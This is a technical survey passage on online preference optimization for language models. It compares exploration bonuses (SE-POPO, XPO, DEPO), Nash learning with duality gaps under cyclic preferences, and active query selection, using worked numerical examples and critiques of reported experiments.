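| Average reward, held-out prompts | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.30% | 91.80% | 92.42% |
| Average reward, AlpacaEval prompts | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
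| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The first four rows use the same reward model as in training. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench use a different judge.

SE-POPO leads in every row that measures quality, but only slightly. It beats XPO by 0.3 points on held-out prompts and 0.6 on the AlpacaEval prompts. Chen and colleagues give no error bars, but Zhang and colleagues report the same comparison with a spread of 0.5 to 0.7 points on each held-out win rate, so the held-out lead over XPO is within the noise. The largest gain, on AlpacaEval 2.0, is the least trustworthy because Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval to choose the bonus weight from five candidates. They also consider the public benchmarks poor evidence, since a developer would normally train and evaluate with the same judges.

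The longer responses follow from the bonus. Pushing down the probability of existing responses encourages the model to write longer ones, and both XPO and SE-POPO do this. SE-POPO's responses were 4% longer than DPO's and twice as long as the starting model's. Chen and colleagues think the full bonus would counteract this, but they couldn't run it. On nine academic benchmarks, their table has SE-POPO ahead on four after the third iteration, XPO on three and DPO on two. (Their text gives the last two counts the other way round.)

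### The sampler ablation and its swapped numbers

A separate experiment tests the choice of opponent. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO without a bonus, once with both responses from the current policy and once with the second response from the starting model. They measured the win rate against the starting model and the average reward:

| Second response from | Win rate, iteration 2 | Win rate, iteration 3 | Reward, iteration 2 | Reward, iteration 3, as printed | Reward, iteration 3, probably |
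|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 86.95% | 91.24% | −3.35 | −2.63 | −0.02 |
| Starting model | 86.83% | 89.44% | −4.09 | −0.02 | −2.63 |

The two rewards for iteration 3 look swapped. As printed, they would mean that the starting model was by far the better opponent, but the text concludes the opposite and describes its reward distribution as barely changing between iterations 2 and 3. The main results also include DPO with both responses from the current policy. Its average reward after iteration 3 is −0.02, with nearly the same win rate (91.30%).

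Zhang and colleagues ran a similar ablation with their own algorithm and list −4.09 and −2.63 for the starting model as opponent. These figures support the correction less than they seem to, because they may have come from the earlier paper. Two separate experiments are unlikely to agree to the second decimal on both rewards.

With the correction, the ablation matches the theory's prediction. The win rates after iteration 3 differ by 1.8 points, and the average rewards differ by 2.6. A policy that beats the starting model on nine prompts out of ten can still have a lot of room to improve, and comparing it with the starting model rarely shows where.

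This is still one run per setting, and another explanation would fit as well. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred response dominates DPO training, while the quality of the rejected one may matter little. The preferred response is the better of two good attempts when both come from the current policy, but it is usually the current policy's only attempt when the opponent is the starting model. The weak opponent may therefore hurt mainly because it replaces a second good response.

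### Is a fixed reference sampler uninformative?

Chen and colleagues argue that an algorithm that always takes its second response from the reference policy is bound to perform poorly. Yet the theoretical version of XPO does this, and so does greedy sampling, which achieves regret of order log T on the penalized objective. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm also does this when its initial data cover good responses. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the reward range and the penalty weight.

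The logarithmic bound for greedy sampling assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The slope of the logistic curve then never falls below 0.197, so a comparison with any response, however weak, is at least 79% as informative as a comparison with an equally good one. Chen and colleagues' objection applies only when rewards range over several points.

The penalty weight β matters because the ratio limit behind greedy sampling is exp(R_max/β) for a reward range of R_max. If β equals the reward range, the limit is about 2.7, so the reference policy's responses are much like the optimal policy's, and comparisons with them are relevant to the penalized loss. At β = 0.1 and a range of 10, the limit is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful, and the reference policy may never produce a response nearly as good as the optimal policy's.

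Even with a wide reward range and a light penalty, the harm from drawing the second response from the reference policy depends on how often that policy gives a good response. With the stretched rewards of 10, 9 and 0 and β = 1, the optimal policy gives A 48% of the time, B 52% and C almost never, so the useful comparison is A against B. Drawing both responses from the optimal policy produces that pair in 50% of queries, while drawing the second from the reference policy produces it in 20%. The learner needs about 2.6 times as many labels, rather than 22,000 times as many, because the reference policy still gives A or B 40% of the time. If it gave them only once in 10,000 responses, the labels would be nearly useless.

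Replacing the sampler isn't always enough either. At β = 10 with the same rewards, the optimal policy gives C 37% of the time, and its exact probabilities depend on the reward gap between C and the other responses. Comparisons with C are lopsided whichever policy supplies it, so a better sampler wouldn't reveal the size of that gap.

Real runs with language models seem to be closer to Chen and colleagues' case. Their β was 0.1, and Zhang and colleagues report that average reward on the AlpacaEval prompts rose from −7.92 for the starting model to about zero after three iterations. A developer using such a light penalty should probably refresh the sampler. But in the corrected ablation, average reward still rose from −4.09 to −2.63 against the starting model, so "uninformative" is too strong a word.

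### DEPO: a bonus that depends on the data collected

POPO's bonus depends on predicted wins and doesn't record which comparisons the learner has already made. Zhang and colleagues add this in DEPO (data-dependent exploration for preference optimization). They turn each response into a list of 512 numbers by averaging the starting model's internal activations over the response's tokens and compressing the result. The feature vector ψ of a pair is the difference between its two lists. A matrix V accumulates the vectors of all past pairs, and the uncertainty about a new pair is

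b = width · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

The uncertainty is large if ψ points in a direction that past comparisons have rarely covered. With a single feature, it falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. DEPO adds b to the estimated reward gap before computing the win rate, so its predictions are more optimistic for unfamiliar kinds of pairs.

In theory, the benefit is a regret bound that adapts to the task, but apart from logarithmic factors this bound is never better than the general one. The main exploration term is of order e^O(S) · √(dT/γ) if every direction among the d features receives an average coverage of at least γ in each round, and e^O(S) · d√T otherwise. Because the feature vectors have length at most 1, γ can't exceed 1/d. The first expression is smallest at γ = 1/d, where it equals the second.

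The practical version also departs from the theory. It computes the bonus only for pairs already collected, where b is a fixed number. So b can affect training only by shifting the point on the logistic curve where the bonus acts. Zhang and colleagues scale b to a typical size of 0.02, which changes the slope of the curve by at most 2%. Their printed formula also raises the probability of the sampler's responses, whereas the simplified POPO bonus lowers it. Unless the sign is a misprint, this difference may affect training more than the uncertainty does.

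After three iterations in the same set-up, DEPO won 74.1% ± 0.5 on held-out prompts, compared with 73.2% ± 0.5 for POPO, 72.9% ± 0.6 for XPO and 72.5% ± 0.7 for DPO. On the AlpacaEval prompts it won 92.8%, against 92.4% for POPO, a difference within the noise. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score was 41.56 ± 0.60, against 40.13 ± 0.71 for POPO. The comparisons it collected were spread a little more evenly over the feature space. One of the team's checks suggests that the average rewards are noisier than the error bars indicate. With the bonus weight cut to a tenth, DEPO should behave much like DPO, but its average reward on held-out prompts was −3.89 and DPO's was −2.36.

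The largest differences were on programming problems, where the program that passed more tests was labeled as preferred. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct trained with DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems and 18.8% of the medium ones on its first attempt, compared with 58.2% and 15.0% when trained with POPO. On hard problems, it solved 9.7% with DEPO and 9.2% with POPO. These results have no error bars.

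## Scoring a policy when preferences have no underlying reward: Nash policies and the duality gap

Preference regret counts wins, but its benchmark still comes from a reward, because the optimal policy in the formula is the one with the highest expected reward. General preferences need not have a reward behind them. Suppose these are the true win probabilities of three responses:

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C |
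|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | – | 70% |
| C | 60% | 30% | – |

A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so no response beats both of the others. As in the running example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

### No best response to compare with

Regret in win probability is the chance that the best response beats the chosen one, minus one half. If A is the benchmark in the cyclic example, choosing C gives a regret of −0.1. A learner that always queries C against itself would have a cumulative regret of −100 after 1,000 rounds, so it would outperform the benchmark. The same problem arises with B or C as the benchmark. Preference regret doesn't help either, because the best reply to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A.

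A developer could ignore the cycle, fit a Bradley-Terry reward and release the response with the highest score. But Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted reward then depends on which responses the training data compares. In the cyclic example, equal numbers of labels on the three pairs give fitted rewards of 0.41, 0 and 0, so A scores highest. If both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference policy, the rewards are 0.33, 0.57 and 0, so B scores highest, although A beats B 80% of the time. More labels don't fix this. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, both datasets would give the same reward gaps.

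Cycles can appear even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

The cycle in the table is slightly too strong to come only from annotators with consistent rankings. Someone with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if every annotator had one, the three percentages would add up to at most 200%. They add up to 210%, so at least one annotator in ten must individually have cyclic preferences.

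### Four ways to choose a winner

Voting theory offers several definitions of a winner:

| Winner | Definition | What a developer would release in the cyclic example |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | beats every other response more than half the time | nothing, because there is none |
| Copeland | beats the largest number of other responses | any of the three, because each beats one other |
| Borda | has the highest average win rate against the others | A (60%, against 45% for B and for C) |
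| von Neumann | a mixture that no response beats more than half the time | A with probability 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2 |

All four definitions select A in the running example with rewards 2, 1 and 0.

The Borda and Copeland winners depend on which other responses are on the list. Suppose the model can also phrase C in two other ways, and people judge all three versions identically. A's average win rate falls to 50% and B's rises to 57.5%, so B becomes the Borda winner. B is also the Copeland winner, since it now beats three responses, even though A still beats B 80% of the time. A language model can word any answer in many ways, so this dependence is a serious weakness. The von Neumann winner changes only in that the three versions of C share C's probability of 1/2.

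Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) introduced the von Neumann winner in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* to overcome the limitations of the Borda and Copeland winners. When the best choice depends on context, they define the von Neumann winner as a probability distribution over policies, and they prove that it always exists. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe one of their algorithms as two copies of a standard bandit algorithm playing against each other.

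When three responses form a cycle, the Nash mixture gives each one a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins over 50% are 0.3 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A, so A gets 0.2/0.6, B gets 0.1/0.6 and C gets 0.3/0.6. C has the largest share because it is the only response that beats A, and without C, A would beat any policy that sometimes gives B.

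This mixture is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a response and try to win the comparison. It is known as the Nash policy, and training a language model to find it is called Nash learning.

Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash policy also represents a divided population better than a reward-maximizing policy does. Their example has three responses and three types of people. Each type firmly prefers one response to another and is indifferent about the other pairs, and together the firm preferences form a cycle. If 31.3% of people belong to the first type and 34.3% to each of the others, a reward-maximizing policy always gives the first response. If the shares change to 35.3%, 32.3% and 32.3%, it always gives the second. In both cases, the Nash policy gives each response about one third of the time.

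It is less clear whether this mixture is good for users, because it gives everyone a random draw, including people whose preferences the model could have learned by asking.

### The duality gap

Regret measured against the Nash policy can be zero even when the learner's policy is not a Nash policy. Hilgendorf describes regret definitions of this kind, in which the loss of a response depends on how it does against the von Neumann winner. In the cyclic example, A, B and C each win half their comparisons with the Nash policy, so the regret is zero whatever the learner queries, even if it always gives B.

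The duality gap uses the strongest opponent instead:

gap(π) = (highest win rate of any opponent against π) − (lowest win rate of π against any opponent)

Since the two win rates add up to one, the gap is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) notes that the gap is never negative and is zero only at a Nash policy.

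| Policy | Strongest opponent | Opponent's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 60% | 0.2 |
| Always B | A | 80% | 0.6 |
| Always C | B | 70% | 0.4 |
| Uniform mixture | A | 56.7% | 0.13 |
| Reference policy | B | 59% | 0.18 |
| Nash policy | any | 50% | 0 |

The untrained reference policy has a smaller gap than a policy that always gives A, the Borda winner. The gap is smaller for policies that are harder to beat, and a mixture of responses is usually harder to beat than a single response.

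### The game with a KL penalty

Most papers on language models include the KL penalty for both players:

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)

The first player wants J to be high and the second wants it to be low. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the game has exactly one equilibrium with the penalty. Without the penalty there can be many, as when three versions of C share C's probability.

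The Nash policy π* of this game satisfies

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π*)/β)

This is the optimal policy for a penalized reward, except that the win rate of y against π* replaces the reward of y. In the cyclic example, the Nash policy at β = 1 gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.10, 0.33 and 0.57, which is almost the reference policy. At β = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.23, 0.37 and 0.40, and at β = 0.01 they are 0.34, 0.19 and 0.47, close to the unpenalized mixture.

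The gap has the same form as before, with J in place of the win rate. Papers report it in two ways. Wu and colleagues measure only the first player's loss,

½ − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂)

while Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, use the duality gap for both players. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) show in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that the second is twice the first. Swapping the players turns J into 1 − J. So if the strongest opponent pushes π down to ½ − ε, the same opponent in the first player's seat scores ½ + ε against π. The difference is 2ε. A reader comparing two bounds has to check which version each paper uses, especially as some papers call the one-player version the "dual gap".

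The penalty changes the ranking of policies:

| Policy | Duality gap without a penalty | Duality gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Always B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Always C | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Uniform mixture | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Reference policy | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Nash policy without a penalty | 0 | 0.04 |
| Nash policy at β = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 |

Of the three single-response policies, always giving A scores best without a penalty but worst with one, because the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time. The unpenalized Nash policy does no better than the untrained model on the penalized duality gap.

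### One fixed opponent or a new one every round

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) list four ways to add up the gaps of the successive policies a learner produces. The sum can include both players or only the first, and it can compare either the whole run with one fixed opponent or each policy with its own strongest opponent.

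The choice of opponent makes a large difference under cycles. Suppose a learner always gives A for 200 rounds, then B for 100 and C for 300. Any fixed opponent wins exactly half of the 600 comparisons on average, so the regret against a fixed opponent is zero. But if the opponent may change every round, it plays C, then A, then B, and the first player's regret is

200 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.3 + 300 × 0.2 = 110

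The run as a whole is unbeatable, even though every policy in it is easy to beat. Dudík and colleagues score both players against fixed opponents. Ye, Wu, Lee and their colleagues score only the first player, against a new strongest opponent each time. Lee and colleagues argue that the second player can be left out because only the first player's policy gets deployed.

### What the gap measures if Bradley-Terry holds

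Without a penalty, the response with the highest reward beats every other response more than half the time, so always giving it is a Nash policy. The duality gap of always giving a response with a reward shortfall of s is

2σ(s) − 1

In the running example, the duality gap is 0.46 for B and 0.76 for C, so it less than doubles although C's reward shortfall is twice B's. The gap is about half the shortfall when the shortfall is small, and it cannot exceed 1. Unlike a small preference regret against a weak sampler, a small duality gap guarantees that most of the policy's responses are nearly as good as the best one, because the opponents include the best response.

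A small duality gap does not guarantee that a policy's worst responses are tolerable. Suppose one policy always gives B, while another gives A 90% of the time and an awful response, with reward −10, the other 10%. The second policy's expected reward is 1.2 below the optimum, and the first's is only 1 below. But the second has a duality gap of 0.10, compared with 0.46 for the first, and its responses are preferred 66% of the time when the two are compared directly. The gap alone is therefore not enough for someone worried about rare but disastrous answers.

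The KL penalty also has a stronger effect when win probabilities replace rewards, because win probabilities differ by at most a quarter as much. At β = 1, the Nash policy for the running example gives A 13%, B 33% and C 53% of the time, whereas the optimum for the penalized reward gives them 34%, 38% and 28% of the time. Lowering β to about 0.2 in the game leads to nearly the same policy as the penalized reward does at β = 1. Ye and colleagues mention another solution, replacing the win probability in the game with the log-odds. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the reward difference, so the game splits into two separate reward problems.

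### Computing the Nash policy of a known preference model

Ye and colleagues separate two easily confused problems: computing the Nash policy when the win probabilities are known, and learning those probabilities from a limited number of labels. Progress on the first gives a developer little information about how many annotators it needs.

The first problem is harder than maximizing a reward, because a learner who always switches to the best reply goes round the cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Mirror descent avoids this by taking small steps. With step size s, the update is

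new π(y) is proportional to π(y) · exp(s · [P(y beats π) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))])

Responses that do well against the current policy become more likely, and the logarithm pulls the policy back toward the reference. In the cyclic example at β = 0.1, B gains fastest at first because the reference policy mostly gives C. A gains more slowly but speeds up as B becomes more common. With a small enough step, the penalty damps these swings until the policy settles at the Nash policy.

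Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, is based on this idea. The language model generates one response, and an opponent that blends the current policy with the starting one generates the other. A preference model takes both responses as input and estimates the chance that the first wins, and this estimate is the training reward. The blend saves memory because the developer doesn't need to store earlier versions of the model. A variant, Nash-EMA, uses a running average of past parameters as the opponent. Munos and colleagues tested the approach on summarization, with another language model as the judge.

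INPO, which Nan and colleagues study as the standard iterative method, trains the language model on labelled pairs without a separate preference model. It uses a squared loss whose minimizer is approximately the next mirror descent step.

If a preference model already exists, these updates need no new labels, but the result is only as good as that model. Suppose a developer has many labels comparing A with B and B with C, but none comparing A with C. A Bradley-Terry model would multiply the odds from the first two comparisons and predict that A beats C 90% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Under the model's predictions, always giving A is the Nash policy and has a duality gap of zero, but under the true preferences its gap is 0.2.

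### Learning the preferences: which opponent to query

Only C can beat a policy that mostly gives A, so the learner has to know how A does against C. Comparing A with itself reveals nothing, and comparing it with B only confirms that A wins. The useful opponent is therefore the one that might beat the current policy, though the learner may not yet know which one that is.

Ye and colleagues handle this with two policies. The main policy is the Nash policy under the current estimates. The second, which they call the enhancer, supplies the other response in each pair, and the learner chooses it to maximize

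(possible error in the main policy's win rate against it) / √(λ + squared errors on the pairs collected so far)

where λ is a small positive constant. The maximum runs over all candidate preference functions, so the ratio is large if some function fits the old data well but disagrees strongly about the new matchup. Suppose the learner has 100 labels on A against B, 100 on B against C and 5 on A against C. With λ = 1, a main policy that always gives A is about four times as uncertain against C as against B, so the enhancer gives C.

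The learner updates both policies, collects a large batch of labels and repeats. Ye and colleagues prove that one of the main policies comes within ε of the Nash value after about 2d batches, each of size

18 · T · log(2T · N/δ) / ε²

Here T is the number of batches, N the number of candidate preference functions, δ the probability that the guarantee fails, and d a measure of how often new data can differ from the learner's predictions. With T = 10, N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, each batch has about 930,000 labels. Halving ε quadruples the batch size, which corresponds to cumulative regret of order √T.

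Wu and colleagues improve this to order log T and drop the enhancer. Their greedy sampling works as it does under Bradley-Terry, except that the learner fits a preference function instead of a reward and draws the first response from its Nash policy. The second response still comes from the reference policy. The regret is of order

exp(1/β) · d · log(N · T/δ)

The improvement again comes from the KL penalty, which makes the loss proportional to the squared estimation error. In a game, the strongest opponent changes with the policy, so Wu and colleagues first fix that opponent. The Nash policy scores at least ½ against any opponent, so the best reply to the fixed opponent also scores at least ½ against it. The learner's loss is therefore at most the difference between the best reply's score and the learner's score against that opponent. This is close to a reward problem in which a response's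 reward is its win rate against the fixed opponent.

The greedy learner also explores without a bonus here, because its probabilities stay within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy's. This bound holds for any preferences, since win rates lie between 0 and 1. Under Bradley-Terry, it requires rewards that span at most 1.

The query rules behave differently when the learner makes a mistake. Suppose that, at β = 0.1, the learner wrongly believes that A beats C 90% of the time. Its Nash policy then gives A 79% of the time, B 13% and C 8%. This is how often each rule compares A with C:

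| Second response from | Share of queries that compare A with C |
|---|---|
| The same policy | 12% |
| The reference policy | 48% |
| An enhancer that always gives C | 79% |

Greedy sampling corrects the mistake quickly here because the reference policy gives C 60% of the time. If the reference policy gave C once in 1,000 responses, the comparison would come up in roughly one query in 1,000, and the enhancer would have a large advantage.

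Ye and colleagues can't compute the enhancer exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with best-of-n sampling. They sample four responses from the main policy, use the preference model to run a small tournament among them, and take the winner as the second response. A learner whose preference model wrongly favors A over C would therefore seldom pick C as the opponent, which is the opposite of what the theory requires.

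On 78% of held-out prompts, the online method beat a model trained with the same type of loss on a fixed dataset. This result supports collecting new data but doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent.

### Getting rid of the exponential factor

The factor exp(1/β) in the greedy bound is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.01. Nan and colleagues show that at least some methods can't escape a factor of this kind. They construct a problem in which INPO, sampling only from its own policies, keeps a duality gap above a fixed constant with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

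4 · n · (T + 1) ≤ δ · exp(1/(4β))

where n is the number of samples per round. With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this covers about 900 million samples. The result says nothing at β = 0.1, where the right-hand side is below 1.

Their algorithm ENPO adds two things. One is a term that raises the probability of the learner's own recent responses, which keeps each policy close to the previous one and stabilizes the mirror descent step. The bonus in XPO has the opposite sign. The other addition is an explorer, a sampling policy under which the current policy could still differ most from some alternative, given the pairs collected so far. The bound grows like √T without any factor exponential in 1/β. The price is an enormous number of samples, of order t³ in round t, or about 25 million over 100 rounds. A second algorithm, BENPO, has a regret of order

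(d/β) · log(N · T/δ)

but needs an exact Nash policy in every round, and it searches for the most uncertain opposing response for each prompt.

Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor by assuming better data. They describe each response by d numbers and let the win probability be a logistic function of a score that changes sign when the two responses swap places. Three features, one for each response, are enough to represent the cyclic example. Their greedy learner takes the second response from a fixed policy that covers every direction in feature space. The regret is at most of order

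the smaller of (d⁴/(β · c)) · (log T)² and d² · √(T/c) · log T

where c measures how well this policy covers the direction it covers least. With one feature per response, c is simply the probability of the rarest response, which is 0.1 for the reference policy and 1/3 for a uniform opponent. (Nan and colleagues list this result among those with a factor of exp(1/β), but the theorem has 1/c instead.)

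The √T expression doesn't depend on β, so the guarantee still holds as the penalty goes to zero. The proof also works for penalties other than the KL divergence, as long as they are strongly convex, meaning they curve upward at least as fast as some quadratic. But the bound grows quickly with the number of features d, because c can't exceed 1/d. With ten features, the bound is uninformative for any run shorter than tens of millions of comparisons, even ignoring constant factors.

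Nan and colleagues also ran experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DENPO, a simplified ENPO. They trained each method for three iterations, with 20,000 prompts per iteration. At the default step size, INPO and DENPO did about equally well on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates of 53.7% and 52.0%. With a step eight times as large and a smaller KL penalty, DENPO rose to 58.3% and INPO fell to 30.2%, below the untrained model's 34.8%.

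So the changes appear to make training much more stable. This doesn't show that Nash learning handles cycles better, because the training labels came from a reward model that gives each response a single score, and such labels can't form a cycle. DENPO and INPO also differed in how many responses they drew per prompt and in whether they filtered the pairs.

### How often are preferences cyclic?

Most of the measurements concern AI judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 0.02 for GPT-4o's labels for a set of ranked responses, and a weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was less consistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive in all four scenarios tested, more so when the models it compared were closer in quality, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was worse. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes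 the pairwise preferences of language models as frequently intransitive.

There is less evidence of cyclic preferences in people. Whether individuals have them is a long-standing research subject, according to Munos and colleagues. Cycles arise more easily when many people's preferences are combined. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under simple models of how people rank responses, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. A language model has so many possible responses that some cycle is almost certain, but a cycle among poor responses does no harm.

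*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs cyclic preferences by switching criteria from pair to pair, for example from honesty to helpfulness, and evaluates a model on them. This shows that a more flexible model can learn cycles, but not that annotators produce them.

Label noise limits the accuracy of any reward model, so the roughly 70% accuracy that Ye and colleagues cite for fitted Bradley-Terry models is weak evidence for their suggestion that such models miss something. In the running example, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 73% of the labels on A against B. Noise also creates apparent cycles. If one person labels each of the three pairs once, the labels form a cycle 13% of the time, even though Bradley-Terry holds exactly.

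Their other evidence is stronger. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a preference model that reads both responses together, using the same data and the same starting model. The preference model was more accurate on reasoning problems, with 80.7% against 74.2% for Gemma-2B and 94.8% against 87.8% for LLaMA3-8B. On chat and safety, their accuracies differed by at most about two points. But the gain on reasoning may have nothing to do with cycles, because it is easier to spot an error in a solution next to another solution.

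### The case for staying with Bradley-Terry

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are most common among responses of nearly equal quality. Ignoring cycles also does the least harm there. If no response in a cycle beats another more than 55% of the time, a policy that always gives the same one of them has a duality gap of at most 0.1 against the others. The cycle in this section's example is much stronger.

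Some cycles are also mistakes. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* treats transitivity as generally desirable and a sign of a more capable judge, at least without a curated set of cyclic human preferences to test against. If a bias toward length makes an AI judge prefer C to A, a Nash policy will give C more often, whereas a reward model would at least average the bias over all of C's comparisons.

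A reward is also simpler to use because the learner needs one score per response instead of a win probability for every pair, and it can rank a new response without choosing an opponent. Training then maximizes a fixed objective, whereas in a game the value of each response changes with the policy.

Before deciding, a developer can test for strong cycles by collecting repeated labels on every pair among a few good responses and checking whether the odds multiply as Bradley-Terry requires. In the cyclic example, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A wins about 18 of 20 comparisons with C, but the true average is 8. A difference this large would show up in almost any sample of 20. If the discrepancies among good responses are small, the reward-based losses are probably adequate.

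## Choosing the next pair: one set of beliefs, different queries

A loss doesn't determine the next query by itself. The choice also depends on what the learner currently believes about the responses. Suppose that early in a run on the running example the learner has normal, independent beliefs about the three rewards:

| Response | Expected reward | Standard deviation | Chance of being the best |
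|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 53% |
| B | 1.8 | 0.6 | 34% |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 13% |

The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, so the learner overrates B and C but ranks all three correctly. (Independence is a simplification. Comparisons reveal only reward gaps, so beliefs formed from real labels would be correlated.)

### One round, worked through

On average, the best response has a reward of 2.22 under these beliefs. That is higher than A's expected reward because B or C may turn out to be better. Subtracting the expected reward of the pair's mean, worse or better response from 2.22 gives the expected average, strong or weak regret:

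| Query | Average regret | Strong regret | Weak regret | Standard deviation of the reward gap | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| A against B | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| A against C | 0.72 | 1.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| B against B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| B against C | 0.82 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.29 |
| C against C | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |

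A against A has the lowest expected average regret and the lowest expected strong regret, and its label is worthless.

Weak regret favours comparing A with B. The choice of second response matters here because it protects against a mistake about A. B gives more protection than C because it is better than A with probability 0.37, compared with 0.16 for C.

The information score is p(1 − p) times the variance of the reward gap, where p is the win probability at the expected gap. It's high when the result is hard to predict and the learner is unsure how far apart the two responses are. The pair B and C scores highest and leaves out the response the learner thinks is best.

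Greedy sampling for the KL-regularized loss, as Wu and colleagues define it, chooses responses at random. At β = 1, the policy that is optimal for the expected rewards gives A 18% of the time, B 43% and C 39%. When the second response comes from the reference policy, 38% of queries compare a response with itself, 38% compare B with C, and only 24% compare A with another response. Greedy sampling ignores the standard deviations, so the learner would query the same pairs at the same rates if it knew every reward to within 0.01.

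### Looking more than one round ahead

A learner that minimized average regret one round at a time would always query A against A and never find out whether B is better. Minimizing cumulative regret encourages exploration, because what the learner observes now improves later rounds.

Comparing A with B twice adds 0.1 more average regret per query than comparing A with itself, or 0.2 in total. If B wins once, its expected reward rises from 1.80 to 1.98, still just below A's. If B wins both, which happens about 23% of the time, the learner should switch to B, which then has an expected lead of about 0.15. Averaged over all outcomes, being able to switch gains about 0.03 per later round. The gain from the two queries therefore makes up for their extra regret after seven more rounds under average regret, and after about 22 under strong regret.

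The same calculation shows that the most informative pair, B and C, is not the most useful one for choosing which response to release. Two wins for B over C raise B's expected reward only to 1.97, and two wins for C raise C's only to 1.84. Neither overtakes A, so two labels on this pair can't change the developer's choice. Two wins for C over A would bring those two about level, so switching to C would gain almost nothing. With only two labels left, a developer who wants to release one response would do best to query A and B, although that pair has the lowest information score of the three.

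### What changes as the beliefs sharpen

Suppose that after more labels the expected rewards have reached their true values of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Pairing A with itself still has the lowest average regret and the lowest strong regret, and querying it now makes sense because the chance that B is better than A is about 4 in a million. Under weak regret, once A is in the pair, the choice of the other response makes almost no difference.

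The information score is still highest for B against C, at 0.026 compared with 0.010 for each of the other pairs, even though the learner already assigns a 99.7% probability to B being better than C. Another label on this pair is useless if the developer will release the single best response, but it can help if the developer will release the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1, which depends on the exact size of the gap between B and C.

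Greedy sampling changes the least, and 31% of its queries remain duplicates for as long as the run lasts.

### Querying the most uncertain pair

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, design an algorithm to produce a good released policy, regardless of the quality of the responses it queries. In each round, the learner queries the prompt and pair of responses whose reward gap it is least sure about. At the end, it averages its reward estimates from all rounds and releases the policy that always gives the response with the highest average estimate. In the example above, the learner would query B against C, because the gap between them has the largest standard deviation, 1.17.

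It may seem odd that this helps to find the best response. The argument has three steps:

1. If the learner releases the wrong response to a prompt, its estimates must have ranked that response above the best one. The reward lost is then no larger than the error in the estimated gap between the two.
2. This error is at most a fixed multiple of the learner's uncertainty about that gap. In every round the learner queried a pair that was at least as uncertain.
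3. Each query shrinks the uncertainty. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the uncertainty of the queried pairs has to fall roughly like √(d/T).

The shortfall of the released policy shrinks like 1/√T, even on the worst prompt. The bound also contains the factor √κ, where κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve. Das and colleagues believe this factor is unavoidable when the loss is in units of reward.

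They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. Suppose all prompts but one depend on the same feature, and the remaining prompt also depends on a second feature. Random sampling almost never reveals the second feature, so a learner that extrapolates from the other prompts ranks the remaining prompt's two responses in the wrong order. With a million prompts and 10,000 labels, this happens with probability at least 98%, and the reward lost on that prompt is ln(999,999), or about 13.8.

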